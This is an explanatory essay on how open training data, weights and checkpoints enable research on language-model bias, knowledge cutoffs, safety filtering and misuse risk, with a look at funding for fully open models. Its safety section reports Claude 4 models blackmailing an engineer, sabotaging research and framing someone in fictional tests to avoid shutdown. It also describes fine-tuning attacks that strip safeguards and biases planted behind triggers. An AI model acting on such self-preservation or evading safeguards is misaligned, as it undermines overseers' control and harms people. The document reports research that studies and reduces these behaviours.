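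Neither study settles where the bias came from. OLMo may exaggerate the share of women because its training text does, or because training amplified a mild tendency in the text. Counting the patients described in Dolma would help show which, but nobody outside Google can do the same for Gemma. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) addresses the question for a small model trained on a known collection of hospital notes, and attributes the bias mostly to amplification by the model. That answer is uncertain because ClinicalBERT was built from a general model trained on other text, and some of the bias may have come from there.

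Researchers can also know the cause of a bias by planting it themselves. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on 2,000 synthetic medical questions for each bias, until the model takes a demographic shortcut whenever a certain trigger appears. Researchers can then test bias detection methods against a known answer without any pretraining data. However, a planted bias may not resemble one that a model picks up in pretraining.

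The drug-name study fits Ai2's description better. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, asked whether models know individual drugs or just recognize the endings of their names. They gave ten models invented names such as "dimicillin", and the models often treated them as real drugs of the class that the ending implies. For real drugs, they calculated how much of a model's apparent knowledge remains when only the ending is genuine:

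$$\text{affix score}=\frac{p_{\text{real ending}}-p_{\text{invented}}}{p_{\text{real name}}-p_{\text{invented}}}$$

$p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct definition. If it is 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for a completely invented word, the score is 0.75, so the ending accounts for most of what the model seems to know. In the multiple-choice test of 653 real drugs, Olmo 3 relied mainly on the ending for 120 and Qwen 2.5 for 206. Activation patching located the shortcut in similar layers of both models, so finding it there did not require open data.

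Olmo's training data helped explain the shortcut. The more often a drug appeared in the corpus, the more the model relied on the whole name and the less on the ending, although the correlations were weak (0.17 and −0.21 in the multiple-choice test). The checkpoints showed that the model learns what an ending means early in training and learns about particular drugs later. The same may well be true of Qwen, but Mo and colleagues could not count drug names in its training corpus because Qwen's developers have not released it.

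The study of knowledge cutoffs is probably *Dated Data* by Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) of Johns Hopkins University. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and checked which month's text each model predicted best, a test that requires no access to the training data. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model was best at predicting the 2019 versions. To find out why, the researchers indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens of open training text. They found that new web crawls contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages, and that the usual methods of removing duplicates miss many of them.

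Cheng and colleagues also discuss models with undisclosed data, but only in an appendix, and they call this discussion speculation because they could not verify it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) has since made a similar estimate for Grok-4, a closed model from xAI. It infers from the model's answers about dated events that the training data runs to at least late 2024. Anyone with access to Grok-4 can repeat the test, but only xAI can check the result against the training data.

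## Safety research, misuse and the gap to the strongest models, 2024 to 2026

The OLMo paper lists risks among the things researchers can study properly only with full access to a model. Much safety research needs less access than that: people with only an API can try to trick a model into misbehaving, and people with the weights can also fine-tune away its refusals or examine its internal activity. Training data matters for finding out where a dangerous ability or habit came from and whether different text would have prevented it.

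### Removing hazardous text before training

Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, by fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests or by suppressing some of its knowledge. These safeguards are fragile in an open-weight model because anyone can fine-tune it again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing safeguards fail within several hundred steps of further training, often fewer. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried instead to prevent the model from learning such knowledge.

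They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, with the same architecture as Pythia, on 550 billion tokens of mostly public web text. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Their strong filter dropped every training document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9 percent in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, they used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the final stage and restored about half of them. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

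The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46 percent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

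The team also attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the sensitive biology text over 10,000 steps. The models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous text. It quickly lost its effect even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

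This experiment depended on control of the pretraining data, because nobody can work out from Llama's weights how the model would have turned out with 8 percent of its training documents removed. The team needed an open corpus, a published architecture and enough computing power to train from scratch, but it didn't need OLMo or any other finished model. It has since released the filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can compare them without paying for the training.

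The filtered models could still use a relevant passage when the team put it in the prompt, and no defense in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, since each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They tested only one size of model, without instruction tuning.

Filtering may also work better on knowledge than on behavior. In 2025, two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data of smaller models and found that the models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tried further attacks on one team's published models and found no consistent benefit from filtering. They suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on such knowledge.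 Other researchers can test this conjecture on the released models.

### What Anthropic could test on Claude

Anthropic has studied such tendencies in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they now think this came mostly from a gap in safety training, rather than from some part of training that accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of chat, so when the model had to act on its own with tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. They think it probably learned those expectations from science fiction.

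They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of added text and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training text | Tokens (millions) | Misbehavior in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Claude behaving well in situations like the tests | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with Claude explaining its ethical reasons | 30 | 3% |
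| A larger set of the same | 85 | 1% |
| Claude advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text resembling the tests, and it led to better results on a broader assessment of Claude's behavior. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

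This is the kind of question the OLMo team wants outsiders to be able to study. Outsiders can't repeat the work on the same models, because they would need Claude's base models, Anthropic's chat data and its training environments. They also can't test the science-fiction explanation directly, by removing such stories from Claude's pretraining data and training again. Kutasov and colleagues did not run that test either; they added text after pretraining. An outside team could try the direct test with Olmo's data, if it could afford the training and if the resulting model was capable enough to attempt blackmail.

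Outsiders can do some related work with weights alone. *Model Spec Midtraining*, which Anthropic lists as a companion study, used Llama and Qwen models, and the fine-tuned versions are public. Outsiders can therefore check the general method without any developer's pretraining data, but they can't check the claims about Claude this way.

Such checks matter because a method that works in one laboratory can fail in another. Anthropic had earlier implanted false beliefs in a model by training it on synthetic documents. When O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar method with false biology, they found no convincing improvement over filtering, and the documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that their documents were too disjointed to teach a coherent falsehood, and familiar enough in style to help the models exploit the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn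 that other developers' models may respond differently, and they call for replication across laboratories.

### The misuse objection

People can download an open model to do harm as well as to study it. Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledge this in the ethics statement of the OLMo paper, but argue that openness also speeds up research on understanding and reducing harm. They add that a stricter license for OLMo would not remove the overall risk, because other developers had released comparable models under very permissive licenses over the previous year.

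*Deep Ignorance* supports the first reply, since researchers developed its defense with open data and published it for others to use. As a precaution, however, they did not release the text that their filters had removed.

The other two replies are the same argument, which holds only while OLMo is no stronger than the models people can already download. That was true in February 2024, when OLMo scored slightly below Llama 2. But the OLMo team wants its models to be powerful, and the argument would fail if a fully open model became stronger than the best open-weight models. It also doesn't establish whether models at the current level are safe. Every developer can point to the others' releases and be right that one more adds little risk, while the total risk keeps growing.

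The *International AI Safety Report*, which an expert panel led by Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments in January 2025, describes both benefits and risks of open weights. In a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, it says open weights give researchers around the world direct access to models most of them could never afford to build. It also warns that releasing weights could help malicious users, and that nobody can withdraw every copy afterward.

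The models people can download have since become more capable. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI adopted extra precautions for some of their closed models because they could not rule out that the models would help people make weapons. O'Brien and colleagues put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind closed ones then. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months as of September 2026. If that is right, people can now download models generally more capable than the ones that first prompted those precautions, though general ability is only a rough guide to danger. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

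Most of the misuse risk comes from the weights. Training data and intermediate checkpoints add comparatively little for someone who already has the weights, especially when the text came from public web pages. The risk of misuse is therefore mainly a reason not to release weights at all, and much less a reason to oppose the further openness that Beltagy and his co-authors ask for. Withholding only the weights would not eliminate the risk, because anyone with the data, the code and enough money could train the model again.

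### Access for vetted researchers

Developers of closed models could give vetted researchers access to training data and checkpoints, as BigScience did with part of BLOOM's corpus. *Deep Ignorance* relied on a similar arrangement, since the biology documents used for its list of terms and its attacks are available only to researchers who register.

Such access to a leading closed model would let researchers study the system that people use, which is one large advantage over any fully open model. They could count test questions in Claude's training data, or look for the science fiction that Kutasov and colleagues suspect. Retraining Claude without the stories would take far more computing power than these searches, and the developer would probably have to supply it.

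The developer could choose which researchers get access, limit what they publish, and end their access at any time. Other researchers could not check a surprising result unless they were approved too. Students and small groups, who are among OLMo's current users, would probably find it hardest to qualify. Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo until 2026, recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that many graduate students at one leading university told him they were building on it.

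Developers can also restrict access to dangerous knowledge itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter this knowledge out of its model and provide it in a separate database to trusted users only. Anthropic has described a way to confine the knowledge to parts of a model that can be switched on or off. These methods may reduce misuse, but they wouldn't help an outsider find out how the model came to behave as it does.

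### From small open models to the strongest ones

Even a perfectly documented model is of limited use if it behaves differently from the models people worry about. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes the larger reasoning model as the strongest fully open one of its size, but says only that it narrows the gap to Qwen 3 32B, which had come out that April. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 32B. It then ran another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1, which scored more than 5 points higher on a mathematics test and more than 20 points higher on a test of following instructions.

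Developers have released newer open-weight models since. Lambert's (2026) Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, ends its timeline of important releases with Kimi K3 in July 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, both from Chinese companies. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's combined benchmark index on September 1, and open-weight models held the next four. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. A later report from the model-sharing company Hugging Face puts open models two to five months behind, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

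These figures are for models with open weights, and fully open models are further behind. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Lambert, a committed supporter of open models, wrote when he left Ai2 that its models were "obviously" far from the frontier, even compared with others of similar size. He added that fully open methods for training a model after pretraining were "falling further behind".

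Ai2's newest fully open models are much smaller by design. *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 checkpoints. The largest averages 56.5 on Ai2's own set of benchmarks, almost the same as Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, which trained on more than twice as many tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, 150 times as many as the largest Olmicro.

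Some findings carry over from small models to larger ones. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the fifth model's score to within 0.3 points. However, the fifth model is only about twice the size of the fourth, and an average score can rise smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. The OLMo team's failed 70-billion-parameter run is better evidence, because the team's 7-billion-parameter model had the same instability in a milder form. The effect of filtering has also been consistent over a fairly wide range of sizes. An earlier team found that filtering suppressed knowledge in models of up to 500 million parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues found the same at 6.9 billion.

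Pythia is a counterexample, because the link between term frequency and performance was clear only in its models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Every Olmicro model is smaller than that. A researcher looking for the effect in Olmicro might miss it, although Olmicro's better training could make it appear at smaller sizes.

A change in how people use models can matter as much as the models' size. Anthropic's chat-based safety training worked well enough while people mostly talked to Claude, but it was inadequate once Claude began acting with tools. Kutasov and colleagues mostly experimented on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. They have applied the methods to every new Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale. Anthropic therefore has a version of the same problem, though unlike outsiders it can test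 its largest models.

On this evidence, researchers can reasonably use small open models to study the mechanics of training, such as instability or the effect of removing a set of facts. But these models are a poor guide to how a highly capable agent behaves when its goals conflict with its instructions, because they may not be able to reproduce that behavior convincingly.

### Who pays for full openness

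Closing the gap would take money that few organizations are willing to give away. In March 2026 Ali Farhadi stepped down as chief executive of Ai2 to work on larger models. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi and Hanna Hajishirzi, a leader of the OLMo project, soon joined Microsoft. GeekWire later counted at least ten people who had moved from Ai2 to Microsoft, including Dirk Groeneveld, Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Pete Walsh, whom it described as part of the core OLMo team. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures" and said its mission had not changed.

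At the same time, Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing its overall annual grant with funding for specific proposals. The $3.1 billion foundation was created under the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that they expected the foundation to favor practical applications over open foundation models. The foundation said that Ai2's work and mission remained the same and that it was still developing its own plans.

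Ai2 still has considerable resources. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA have committed $152 million over five years to its open models for science. The first of the new computers came online in May 2026, the same month Ai2 announced Beltagy's plans for Olmo. Other new money is for applied work. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports a grant of about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open-source tool for projecting climate change.

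Companies with far larger budgets have mostly chosen to release less. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights and architectural details of its gpt-oss models but not the training data, which it described only as focused on science, coding and general knowledge. Hajishirzi, then still at Ai2, responded that progress depends on open data, training methods, checkpoints and evaluations as well as weights. However, GeekWire reported that OpenAI had avoided directly training the models' written reasoning so that safety researchers could monitor it for signs of deception, and had offered $500,000 for finding new safety problems. Researchers can do both without the training data, but they can't trace a problem they find to its source.

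NVIDIA goes further with its Nemotron models. Lambert says it releases "a good amount, but not all" of their data. Researchers can use the published part to confirm that a test question was in the training data, but they can't use it to rule that out, because the question may be in the part that NVIDIA kept.

Public money is the main alternative. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and, according to Mozilla, released its weights, data and training code. O'Brien and colleagues developed their filters on GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave and ran their attacks on Isambard, a British public computing cluster.
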